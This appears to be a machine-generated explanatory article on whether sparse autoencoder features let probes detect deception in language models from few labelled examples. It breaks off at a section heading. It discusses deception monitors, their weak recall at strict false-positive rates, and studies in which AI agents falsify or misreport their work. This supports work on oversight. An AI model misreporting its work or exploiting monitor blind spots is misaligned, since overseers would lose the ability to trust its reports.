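# Do sparse autoencoder features help to train a classifier for deception from few labelled examples?

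## What are SAE features and activation probes, and why are labels for deception scarce?

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal numbers, called activations, as input and estimates whether a concept is present, such as spam in an email or deception in an answer. It learns from labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite the same activations as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called features. A probe can take these features as input instead of the raw activations. If this reduces the number of labelled examples a probe needs, it would help most with concepts for which trustworthy labels are rare, including deception.

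### Activations and dense probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model that researchers often use for this kind of work, has 42 layers, and each activation has 3,584 numbers. Most probes and SAEs use activations from the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. An activation from the residual stream at layer 20 therefore contains the information about the text so far that the layers up to that point have passed on.

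Many researchers assume that a model represents concepts as directions in the space of activations, an idea that Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, introduce under its usual name, the linear representation hypothesis. If a concept has a direction, a very simple classifier can find it. The usual choice is logistic regression, which computes for an activation *x*

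$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the concept is present, *w* holds one weight for each number in the activation, and *b* is an offset. Training searches for the *w* and *b* that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i)) \,\big] + \lambda R(w)$$

where the label *y* is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The sum grows when the classifier is confidently wrong. The last term is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, an L1 penalty their absolute values. The pull of an L2 penalty fades as a weight approaches zero, so training ends with many small weights. An L1 penalty pulls equally hard all the way down and sets the weights of unhelpful inputs to exactly zero. A dense probe is a small classifier, usually logistic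 regression with an L2 penalty, that works directly on activations.

Ten labelled examples are too few to determine 3,584 weights. In general, infinitely many choices of *w* separate the ten without error but give different predictions on new examples, and the penalty determines which one is learned. A learning method's preference for some solutions over others, independent of the labels, is called its inductive bias. L2 regression favours solutions that spread small weights over many inputs, and L1 regression favours solutions that use few inputs.

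According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to diagnose what information a model's internal states hold, and have since turned them into safety monitors. Probes are attractive partly because they reuse internal states the model has already computed, which takes less compute than having a second language model process the whole text.

### Sparse autoencoders and their features

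An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. In the form that Lieberum and colleagues give,

$$f(x) = s(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder turns the activation into a much longer list of numbers, *f(x)*, with one entry for each feature: the strength of that feature on this token. The decoder multiplies each strength by the feature's direction, a vector as long as the activation, and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. A feature is thus one unit of the SAE, with a fixed direction and a strength that varies from token to token. (Many papers say "latent" instead.)

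On any one token most strengths are zero. The function *s* sees to that. In Gemma Scope, the open collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models, *s* is a "JumpReLU", which sets a strength to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active features, and α sets the penalty for each one. The SAE must therefore reconstruct the activation as accurately as it can while using few features, and the formula uses no labels. Other designs enforce sparsity differently. The baseline SAE in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) penalises the sum of the feature strengths, which has the side effect of shrinking all of them. The paper's own "TopK" design keeps a fixed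 number of the largest strengths and needs no penalty.

The width of an SAE is the number of features it has, and its L0, a measure of sparsity, is the average number of features active on one token. For example, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) studied spam detection with a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, which has a width of 16,384 and an L0 of 408. This SAE has about 4.6 features for every number in the activation, and 2.5% of them are active on an average token. SAEs with the same width can have different L0s. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, lists another Gemma Scope SAE with the same layer and width but an L0 of 68. Width also varies between SAEs for the same model. The SAEs in *HalluSAE* (2026), a study of hallucination detection on Gemma-2-9B, have 131,072 features, 36.6 times the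 length of the activation.

Nobody decides in advance what the features stand for. Whether any of them matches a concept someone wants to detect depends on luck, the training text, and the SAE's width and L0.

### How an SAE probe works

An SAE probe is a small classifier that works on the strengths of *k* selected features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, set out the recipe that later comparisons have largely followed:

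1. Run the language model on every labelled example and take the activation of the last token at the chosen layer.
2. Pass each activation through the SAE's encoder, which gives one strength per feature.
3. For each feature, compute its average strength over the positive examples and over the negative examples, and take the absolute difference.
4. Keep the *k* features with the largest differences and discard the rest.
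5. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on those *k* strengths.

In symbols, let *z* stand for a feature's strength, a bar for the average over training examples, and a plus or minus sign for the class of those examples. The third step then gives feature *i* the score

$$d_i = \lvert\, \bar{z}_i^{+} - \bar{z}_i^{-} \,\rvert$$

The L1 penalty is based on a guess that only a few features are relevant to any one concept. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly keep *k* = 16 features, which makes the probe easy to inspect and may reduce overfitting, or *k* = 128 for better performance. Tyagi and Heimersheim keep 1,024.

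The labels are used both to pick the features and to set their weights. With only one positive example, the positive average is just that example's feature strengths, including any that are peculiar to it. Tyagi and Heimersheim also acknowledge that the selection rule doesn't account for differences in scale between features. Suppose one feature averages 40 on positives and 33 on negatives, with wide overlap, while another averages 3 on positives and never activates on negatives. The rule ranks the first feature higher, although the second separates the classes better. Citing the earlier work, they report that correcting for scale helps when *k* is below about 32 and makes little difference for larger *k*.

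The recipe above uses only the last token, but deception may appear anywhere in a long text. Pooling combines the values from all tokens into one vector, for instance by taking the mean or maximum of each entry across tokens. Tyagi and Heimersheim tried both, along with the last token alone and a softmax-weighted sum, which gives some tokens more weight than others. An attention probe learns from the labels which tokens to weight heavily. Pooling can be used with both dense probes and SAE probes, so a comparison that uses it for only one of them measures the effect of pooling as well as the effect of the features.

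### Measuring a detector

A probe outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it flags an example. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the probe's performance without a fixed threshold. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A single SAE feature can be an excellent detector. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature in a Gemma Scope SAE that detects texts containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.999, but the best single feature for telling whether a headline dates from Barack Obama's presidency reached 0.782.

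A probe with a high AUC can still be a poor monitor. When honest behaviour vastly outnumbers deception, a monitor needs a threshold that very few honest cases cross. The useful measure is then recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of deceptive cases the probe catches when, say, 1% of honest cases set it off. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained dense probes on records of AI agents carrying out everyday tasks in simulated applications. One probe was trained to detect falsification, meaning an explicit claim contradicted by the record of the agent's actions. Its AUC was 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of falsifications at a false-positive rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%. Among 10,000 honest records and 10 falsified ones, the stricter threshold would produce about 100 false alarms and catch about two falsifications. Small-sample studies mostly lead with AUC,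 so their probes may be further from practical use than they look.

### Two kinds of scarcity, and the case of deception

Having few labels can mean that labelled examples of both classes are scarce (data scarcity) or that only the target class is scarce while the other is plentiful (positive scarcity). Kantamneni and colleagues created data scarcity by cutting the whole training set in steps from 1,024 examples to 2. Tyagi and Heimersheim argue that positive scarcity is the realistic condition for catching misbehaviour in AI systems, because a mostly well-behaved model produces many examples of good behaviour. Their experiments paired as few as one positive example with 1,750 ordinary emails, or with 340 honest answers in a test of honesty. They gave the rare class more weight in the loss so that the majority class would not dominate the fit.

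With 1 to 10 positives, training on the extra negatives raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty, compared with training on equal numbers of each class. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared. A real monitoring team would have these extra negatives, so a study that shrinks both classes together underestimates how well any probe, dense or SAE, can perform with few positives.

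Deception fits the pattern of positive scarcity for two reasons. The first is that the label depends on more than the words. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. A false statement may be a mistake, so whoever labels it must know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve. The paper counts a system as having a belief to the extent that assuming so predicts its behaviour. MASK, the honesty benchmark Tyagi and Heimersheim use in their experiments, checks what the model believes by asking it a neutral question before a second prompt pressures it to answer falsely. This takes several model runs per label and doesn't establish the model's aims.

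Labels are also scarce because real cases are rare, at least in some of the strongest models. Zhang and colleagues gave nine models tasks designed to tempt them into misreporting their work, and found few deceptive runs for GPT-6 Astra and none for Claude Opus 5 among the runs that their automated judge could decide. Even across all nine models, they found so few real examples of concealment and evasive wording that they had another model write synthetic ones. Their labels record only whether a report misleads, not whether the model meant it to. Smith and colleagues, who have a stricter standard in mind, think it quite possible that current models show no strategic deception at all in natural settings.

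Unlabelled text, by contrast, is plentiful. Each SAE in Gemma Scope was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. Training an SAE takes a lot of computation, but it only has to be done once, and anyone can download the published SAEs. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* now covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The question is whether features learned from unlabelled text can make up for some of the missing deception labels.

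If SAE features reduce the number of labels a probe needs, they must do so by giving it a better inductive bias, because they add no information about the example. The encoder computes them from the activation alone, and the SAE's reconstruction error shows that some of the activation's information is lost. Kantamneni and colleagues hypothesised that a small set of meaningful features would steer a probe towards the right solution when there are too few labels to do so. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a follow-up post by the same team, describes a trade-off in which the benefit of this bias must outweigh the lost information. Researchers can test whether it does by training a dense probe and an SAE probe on the same labelled examples and comparing them on new ones. If the SAE probe does as well with 10 examples of deception as the dense probe does with 20, the SAE has reduced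 the number of labels needed by 10.

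## Why might features learned without labels reduce the number of labels needed?

The expectation that SAE probes need fewer labels rests on four premises:

1. The concept depends on only a few features.
2. The SAE has learned those features, although its training used no labels for the concept.
3. A few labelled examples are enough to pick those features out from thousands of others.
4. A classifier that works on a few inputs overfits less than one that works on thousands.

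If all four premises are true, the SAE has done most of the learning on unlabelled text, and labels are needed only to identify the right features and set a few weights. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this to help little with a large, balanced training set, and more when labels were few, unbalanced or partly wrong. Any one premise can be false while the others are true, and that may be enough to cancel the advantage.

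### L1 regression and irrelevant inputs

The theory is firmest on overfitting. A linear classifier with *n* inputs and no penalty on its weights typically needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to *n*. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, worked out what a penalty changes when only *r* of the *n* inputs matter. For logistic regression with an L1 penalty, Ng proved that it is enough for the number of examples *m* to be of the order of

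$$m \sim \log n \cdot \mathrm{poly}\!\left(r,\, K,\, \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon},\, \log\tfrac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here *K* is a limit on the weights of a good classifier that uses only the *r* relevant inputs, ε is how much the learned classifier's loss may exceed that classifier's loss, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and "poly" is some polynomial. Irrelevant inputs affect the number of labels needed only through the logarithm, so squaring the total number of inputs doubles that number.

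L2 regression has no such guarantee, because rotating all the inputs, in training and testing alike, doesn't change its predictions. The L2 penalty depends only on the length of the weight vector, which rotation preserves. Ng proved that for any method with this property, there is a problem in which the label depends only on whether one input exceeds a threshold, yet the method needs at least on the order of *n*/ε examples, where ε is now the share of wrong predictions. The proof uses an older theorem that some linear classification problem in *n* dimensions needs that many examples, whatever the method. This problem can be rotated until the direction that determines the label coincides with the first input, so that only that input matters. A method unaffected by rotation makes the same predictions as before, so it needs just as many examples.

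Ng also compared the two methods on synthetic data, with 100 training examples and up to 1,000 normally distributed inputs. With one relevant input, the error of L1 regression stayed low even at 1,000 inputs, while the error of L2 regression quickly approached 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. L1 regression also had clearly lower error with three relevant inputs, and when every input was relevant but each had half the weight of the one before.

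An SAE may let a concept depend on one input instead of thousands, but it also increases the number of inputs. For Gemma-2-9B, it replaces 3,584 numbers with 16,384 or more. Under Ng's logarithmic rule, an increase to 16,384 raises the number of labels needed by about 19%, which is a small drawback if the concept does become sparse. If the number of labels grew linearly with the number of inputs, it would be 4.6 times as large, so SAE probes need an L1 penalty or a selection step. L1 regression on the raw activation would bring no comparable benefit, because a direction in activation space usually involves nearly all of the 3,584 numbers.

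We can't tell from either theorem what happens with ten labels. The lower bound for L2 regression applies to the worst-case problem, and a particular concept may be far easier to learn. The upper bound for L1 regression is very loose. With one relevant input, a weight of at most 1, an ε of 0.1 and 16,384 inputs, the constants in Ng's proof give a bound of more than ten billion examples. The bound is useful for understanding how the number of examples needed grows, but the synthetic experiments are better evidence that L1 regression can work with 100 examples.

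### How many labels does it take to pick out one feature?

A simple calculation, the author's own, gives a feel for the small numbers. Take an SAE like the one Tyagi and Heimersheim used for spam, with 16,384 features and an L0 of 408. Suppose that one feature matches the concept perfectly and that all the others are irrelevant. Each irrelevant feature is active on an example with probability *p* = 408/16,384, or about 0.025, independently of the label and of every other feature. With *n* examples per class, an irrelevant feature looks perfect if it happens to be active on all *n* positives and on none of the *n* negatives. The expected number of such chance matches is

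$$E = 16{,}384 \cdot \big[\,p(1-p)\,\big]^{n}$$

| Examples per class | Chance matches, *p* = 0.025 | Chance matches, *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 398 | 3,441 |
| 2 | 10 | 723 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 152 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 7 |
| 7 | below 0.0001 | 0.3 |

With one example per class, about 398 wrong features match the labels by chance, alongside the right one. With three per class, usually only the right feature matches. Including features that are active only on the negatives, which a probe can use just as well, would double the number of chance matches. A wider SAE needs only a few more examples, because at the same activation rate, 64 times as many features produce 64 times as many chance matches, but each additional pair of examples divides that number by 41.

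The right-hand column shows the effect pooling can have. Taking the maximum over all tokens counts a feature as active if it is active anywhere in the text, so the activation rate rises with length. If tokens were independent, 14 would be enough to raise the rate from 0.025 to 0.3. At that rate, with five examples per class, about seven irrelevant features would still match every label by chance. Pooling therefore makes each label less informative about which feature to choose.

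The same arithmetic applies when positive examples are scarce. Each positive example divides the number of chance matches by 40, while each negative removes only 2.5% of them. But negatives are easy to get, and one positive with about 240 negatives brings the expected number of chance matches below one. That helps explain how a detector could work with one positive example. But this calculation assumes that all features have the same activation rate, which they don't. A feature that is active on one text in a thousand has a 17% chance of not activating on any of the 1,750 ordinary emails that Tyagi and Heimersheim used. A single spam email about, say, discount printer ink will activate several features that rare, and we can't tell from the labels which of them has to do with spam.

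Independence fails more seriously when examples share a topic or a format. If five deceptive answers all come from a role-play about selling cars and five honest ones from a general-knowledge quiz, every feature for cars, prices, dialogue or persuasion may separate the ten perfectly. Another hundred examples from the same two sources would rule out none of these features. How many irrelevant features can be ruled out then depends on the number of different sources, which is usually much smaller than the number of examples. Kantamneni and colleagues found a mild case when detecting the phrase "living room". One of the eight features that differed most between the classes had an automatically generated description about "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". They had chosen the features under their standard conditions, with up to 1,024 training examples, far more than should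 be needed to rule out an irrelevant feature if the examples were independent.

The calculation also assumes that the right feature is active on every positive example. If it is active on only 80% of positives, there is a 33% chance that it is active on all of five, so a search for perfect separation would usually reject it. The usual method ranks features by the difference in average strength between positives and negatives. This tolerates some misses, but irrelevant features that separate the examples imperfectly can then rank highly too. There are about 10⁵⁴ ways to pick 16 features from 16,384, so the selection step can overfit before any weight is set, even though a classifier with 16 weights has little room to overfit once its inputs are fixed.

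### Sparse codes and the value of unlabelled data

The idea of learning a sparse code first and a classifier afterwards is older than language models. *Self-taught Learning* (Raina, Battle and colleagues, 2007) proposed using unlabelled images, sounds or texts from the internet to improve a classifier for a task with few labels, even if the unlabelled data didn't contain the task's classes. *Exponential Family Sparse Coding with Applications to Self-taught Learning* (Lee, Raina and colleagues, 2009) describes the method in three steps. The first learns a set of directions such that each unlabelled input is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them. The second keeps the directions fixed and finds, for each labelled example, the weights that best rebuild it while staying sparse. The third trains a standard classifier on those weights. An SAE probe follows the same steps, with language model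 activations as the inputs.

The method improved accuracy on some tasks, but its gains on text were very small. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the original sparse coding model's assumption that inputs are continuous, since they represented each text as a list of which words occur. They adapted the model to such data and report significantly better results on text. SAEs don't have this problem, because the activations they take as input are continuous.

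*The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization* (Coates and Ng, 2011) tested which part of the method was responsible for its success on images by combining several ways of obtaining the directions with several ways of computing the strengths. The directions mattered surprisingly little, and small patches cut at random from the images did about as well as learned ones. The encoder mattered when labels were few. The paper compared full sparse coding, which solves an optimisation problem for every input, with a simple encoder that multiplies the input by each direction and applies a threshold. On CIFAR-10, an image set with plenty of labels, the two were practically equal (78.8% and 78.9% correct with the same learned directions). On two sets with few labels, sparse coding did better than the threshold encoder, with 72.6% against 67.7% on Caltech 101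 (30 labelled images per class) and 59.0% against 54.9% on STL-10.

This is the closest early evidence for a benefit with few labels, but it transfers poorly to SAEs for two reasons. First, an SAE's encoder is a multiplication followed by a threshold or a similar step, so it resembles the encoder that did worse with few labels. Second, pixels are a poor input for a linear classifier, so sparse codes had a lot of room to improve on them. A language model's activations already come from training on vast amounts of unlabelled text, and a dense probe benefits from that training as much as an SAE probe does, so the SAE has to add a further benefit from unlabelled text.

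This benefit is provably limited in some settings. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) compared an ordinary learner with one that knows the exact distribution of unlabelled inputs, which is more than any finite amount of text could reveal. For simple classifiers on a single number, such as thresholds, and a smooth distribution, they proved that this knowledge reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as 2. They conjectured that something similar holds in general without assumptions about how the labels relate to the inputs.

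The answer can change if we assume, as is common, that examples form clusters and that each cluster has one label. Under a strong formal version of this assumption, Ben-David and colleagues found that unlabelled data could cut the number of labels needed by at most a factor of *d*, the number of dimensions. For activations with thousands of dimensions, that limit allows a very large gain. But they also showed that common methods can go wrong even when the data form two groups with one label each. In one example, drawing the boundary where the unlabelled data are thinnest gives an error of 21%, while the best boundary gives 17%. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, accept that both outcomes occur in practice and set out to characterise when unlabelled data help.

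SAE features can reduce the number of labels a probe needs only if the concept matches the structure that the SAE found. Ng's rotation argument shows why it may not. Someone could define a concept by any direction in activation space, including one that depends a little on thousands of features. The SAE would not help with such a concept, however much unlabelled text it was trained on. The hope is that the concepts people care about are not arbitrary directions.

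### Does the SAE learn the features that the concept needs?

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives some reason to hope that sparsity can separate concepts without labels. It assumes that every representation is a sum of a few "atoms" from a large fixed set. It proves that if inputs combine these atoms in sufficiently varied ways, any other set of directions that describes the representations exactly must use more atoms in total or at least twice as many for some input. The paper gives the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and is tempted to invent one word for the pair. The word saves space until a tree appears on its own, when the description needs a second word to cancel the sidewalk. Sparsity therefore favours separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

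From the same hypothesis, they derive that SAEs of increasing width, with suitably chosen sparsity, recover the most prevalent atoms in their training data first. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in each of the five larger SAEs. When two SAEs were trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of their features matched, compared with at most 15% of the directions found by principal component analysis, a standard method that does not require sparsity. These results are evidence against features being accidents of a particular training run, although they come from embeddings rather than the residual-stream activations that most probes use.

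If whether an SAE learns a feature for a concept depends on how common the concept is in its training data, a rare concept may have no feature. Ordinary text contains many examples of people lying to one another but very few of a language model misleading its user. An SAE trained on such text could easily have features for lies in fiction or accusations of fraud but none for a model misleading its user, which is the behaviour a monitor is meant to catch.

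Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, found a more basic problem. In experiments where they knew the true concepts, the directions that SAEs learned were substantially wrong. They generated sparse combinations of up to 10,000 concepts and compressed them into fewer dimensions, as a language model is thought to do. Replacing the SAE's encoder with a slower algorithm that solves for each input's sparse code separately did not meaningfully improve recovery of the concepts, but the same algorithm recovered them almost perfectly when given the true directions. Coates and Ng found instead that the directions hardly matter, but they tested whether the features in combination were good enough to classify images. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also checked whether single features matched single concepts, which is what a probe on a handful of features needs.

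### What a dense probe can learn without the SAE

Even a well-trained SAE loses some of the activation's information, and a dense probe could do the same job as any single feature. Before the threshold is applied, a feature's strength is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus an offset, which is the same form as the score in logistic regression. A dense probe with the same weights would rank the examples in the same order, except that the SAE sets every strength below the threshold to zero. The SAE adds a shortlist of 16,384 candidate directions. With enough labels, a dense probe can find a useful direction without the shortlist, including one that isn't on it, so the argument for SAE probes depends on labels being scarce.

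The equivalence does not hold for combinations of features, because the thresholds make the SAE's output a nonlinear function of the activation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that a model may store each concept along a direction and still store so many that no linear classifier can detect one without interference from the others. For a million concepts of which 100 are active at once, they estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. Gemma-2-9B has 3,584, which is between the two, so in principle a classifier trained on a sparse code could outperform a linear probe on the dense activations even with unlimited labels.

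In synthetic tests, classical sparse coding classified new combinations of concepts more accurately than a linear probe when it could learn good directions. With up to 500 concepts, its accuracy was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the probe. SAE features had no consistent advantage over the raw inputs at any size. The differences were smaller on real activations. Across eight text-classification tasks on Gemma-2-2B, the average accuracy was 95.8% for classical sparse coding, 95.6% for a linear probe on activations and 94.6% for a probe on SAE features. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, the SAE and the linear probe tied at 92.2%. Current SAEs therefore don't provide any benefit that nonlinear decoding might have for ordinary text classification.

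### Wide margins make high dimension harmless

Having thousands of inputs doesn't always hurt a dense probe, which weakens the premise about overfitting. A classical theorem about the perceptron, an early linear classifier, shows why. The perceptron starts with all weights at zero and goes through the examples one at a time. When it misclassifies an example *x*, it adds *yx* to its weights *w*, where *y* is +1 for a positive and −1 for a negative. Suppose that every example has length at most *R* and that some direction *u* of length 1 separates the classes with a margin γ, so that *y*(*u*·*x*) is at least γ for every example.

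Each mistake then raises *u*·*w* by at least γ. It raises the squared length of *w* by at most *R*², because *w* pointed the wrong way on that example and the cross term cannot add length. After *M* mistakes,

$$M\gamma \;\le\; u\cdot w \;\le\; \lVert w\rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{M}\,R \qquad\text{so}\qquad M \le \frac{R^2}{\gamma^2}$$

The limit on the number of mistakes a perceptron makes doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. If the margin is 0.3 times the length of the longest example, the perceptron makes at most 11 mistakes, whether there are 3,584 dimensions or a million. If the margin is 0.03 times that length, the limit is 1,111. L2-regularised regression isn't a perceptron, but it also favours wide margins when the penalty is weak.

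Ng discusses the apparent conflict with the lower bound for rotation-indifferent methods, which include the perceptron. Adding irrelevant inputs doesn't narrow the margin, but it makes the examples longer, and performance depends on the ratio of length to margin. In Ng's synthetic data, every irrelevant input added as much variation as the relevant one, so *R*² grew in proportion to *n* and L2 regression failed. An activation has a fixed number of dimensions, and what matters is how strongly the concept shows in it compared with everything else.

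This leaves SAE probes less room to improve on dense probes than the premises suggest. An SAE learns to reduce reconstruction error, so it is most likely to devote a feature to a direction that is both common and strong. A strong direction also tends to give a dense probe a wide margin, in which case the dense probe needs few labels too. SAE features should help most with a concept that is common enough in the unlabelled text to get its own feature but faint enough in the activation to leave the dense probe a narrow margin. Nothing guarantees that deception meets both conditions.

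### Concepts spread over many features

The argument also fails if the concept depends on many features at once. In Ng's bound, the number of labelled examples needed grows polynomially with the number of relevant inputs, so relevant inputs can raise it far more than irrelevant ones do. Some spread of weight across inputs is tolerable, but an even spread is much worse. L1 regression still performed best in Ng's third experiment, where every input was relevant, because the first few carried nearly all the weight.

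Another calculation by the author shows how hard it is to find the relevant features with few labels. Suppose that a concept raises the average strength of 100 features by half a standard deviation each, and that the features are otherwise independent. Together they separate the classes by five standard deviations, enough for an almost perfect detector. With five examples per class, however, the difference between the two class averages for any one feature has a standard error of 0.63 standard deviations. Among 16,384 features, the largest difference that arises by chance is about four standard errors, or 2.5 standard deviations, and thousands of chance differences are larger than the genuine differences of 0.5. The genuine differences would begin to stand out only at around 130 examples per class. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real feature strengths are mostly zero and far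 from normally distributed.

Deception could well be spread across many SAE features. In Smith and colleagues' strategic sense, it combines a falsehood, the model's belief and an aim. An SAE might represent each of these with several features, or use different features for the falsehood in finance, medicine and code. A few labelled examples might then be only enough to find the features for the one kind of deception they contain.

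## What did the largest small-sample comparison find?

Kantamneni and colleagues tested the argument on 113 classification tasks, with training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples. Adding SAE probes to a set of standard methods did not meaningfully improve average AUC at any training size. The team had hoped for an improvement, and an earlier version of their work had reported an advantage with few labels.

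### The tasks and the probes

Each task is a yes-or-no question about a text of 5 to 1,024 tokens. The tasks range from easy ones, such as recognising Python code, to hard ones, such as telling whether a newspaper printed a headline on its front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The topics include spam, hate speech, emotions in tweets, types of cancer, IT support requests and the occupations of well-known people. In 21 of the tasks, the question is whether the text contains a particular phrase, such as "credit card" or "blood pressure". These tasks should suit SAE probes, because an SAE can easily learn a feature for a common phrase. Each task has at least 100 test examples, and the average is 1,945.

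The main experiments use the activation of the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the layer where the standard methods did best. There are five of these methods, which serve as baselines:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty, the usual dense probe
- PCA regression, which first compresses the activation to at most 100 directions along which the training examples vary most
- *k*-nearest neighbours, which scores a new example by the labels of the training examples most similar to it
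- XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees
- a multilayer perceptron, here a small neural network with one to three hidden layers

The team tried ten settings for each method, such as ten strengths of the L2 penalty. With plenty of data, logistic regression was the best method more often than any of the other four.

To choose the SAEs, they trained probes on every Gemma Scope SAE for this layer. SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, while width made little difference. They kept the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three widths (about 16,000, 131,000 and one million features) and used 16 or 128 features from each. They based these choices on test AUC and acknowledge that this slightly leaks test data. Any effect of the leak would have favoured the SAE probes.

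### The "quiver of arrows" test

With several SAEs and two values of *k*, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on some tasks by luck. The team therefore asked how much a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available, if that practitioner had to choose a method before seeing any test results. They call this the "quiver of arrows" test, with each method as an arrow. For each task and training size, it has four steps:

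1. Train the five baselines and compute a validation AUC for each, normally on labelled examples held back from training.
2. Pick the baseline with the highest validation AUC and record its test AUC.
3. Add the SAE probes to the candidates, pick again by validation AUC, and record the test AUC of the new pick.
4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

With *B* for the baselines and *S* for the SAE probes, the result is

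$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{\,p(B\cup S)} - \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{\,p(B)}, \qquad p(M) = \underset{m \in M}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{val}}_{m}$$

If a baseline still has the highest validation AUC after SAE probes are added, Δ is zero. If an SAE probe has the highest, Δ is positive when that probe also beats the baseline on the test set and negative when it does worse. Adding candidates can therefore lower test performance, because each one might be a poor probe that happens to score well on the validation examples. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that this may put SAE probes at a disadvantage, so they also compared their strongest SAE probe with logistic regression without selecting by validation AUC. The SAE probe still did worse on average, both with plentiful data and under each of the difficult conditions they tried.

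### Ties at the smallest training sizes

Holding back examples for validation is costly when there are only ten, so the validation method depends on the training size.

| Training examples | Source of the validation AUC |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | The training examples themselves |
| 4 to 12 | Leave-two-out: train on all but two examples, test on those two, repeat for every pair |
| 13 to 128 | Six-fold: train on five sixths, test on the remaining sixth, repeat for each sixth |
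| More than 128 | A single split, with 80% for training and 20% for validation |

The 20 training sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so about six of them are 12 or below. With two or three examples, almost any probe can separate the examples it was trained on, so its validation AUC is 1. Leave-two-out is stricter but still coarse. With two examples of each class, only four of the six pairs contain both classes. A probe ranks each of those four correctly or incorrectly, so barring tied scores, its validation AUC can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

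Kantamneni and colleagues report that most methods had a perfect validation AUC at small training sizes. They broke these ties in favour of the SAE probe. Among tied SAE probes, they chose the one from the narrowest SAE, and then the one with the largest *k*. When all methods tied, they therefore always chose the probe on the 16,000-feature SAE with *k* = 128.

At the smallest training sizes, then, the test often replaces a baseline with one particular SAE probe without any evidence that the probe is better. How often the probe is selected at these sizes therefore doesn't measure its quality, and the change in test AUC is more informative. Because the tie-breaking rule favours this probe, the average Δ would have been clearly positive if the probe had learned much better from five examples than the baseline it replaced. But the test could easily miss an advantage of a different SAE probe,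 such as one with *k* = 16 or one million features, because that probe would lose every tie.

Ties also affect the choice of settings within each method. When several penalty strengths give a perfect validation AUC, the validation examples provide no basis for choosing between them, even though the penalty strongly influences what the probe learns from so few labels. A practitioner could do better by using a penalty strength that worked on other tasks.

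The case of two examples, one from each class, is simple enough to work out exactly. Let *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ be their feature strengths, without any rescaling. With the best offset *b*, L1 regression minimises

$$2\log\!\big(1+e^{-m/2}\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1, \qquad m = w\cdot(z^{+}-z^{-})$$

Reducing the first term requires increasing *m*, and the way to do that which adds least to the L1 penalty is to put all the weight on the feature whose strength differs most between the two examples. An SAE probe with *k* = 128 then detects a single feature, and would detect the same one with *k* = 16. If one text happens to end in a question mark and the other doesn't, that may well be a feature for questions. For an L2 dense probe, the same calculation gives weights that point from the negative activation to the positive one, whatever the penalty strength. So with two examples, the experiment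 compares the most different feature with the whole difference between two activations. L1 regression typically gives non-zero weights to no more inputs than there are examples, so with ten examples a probe with 128 features to choose from would use about ten at most.

### Results with few, unbalanced or wrong labels

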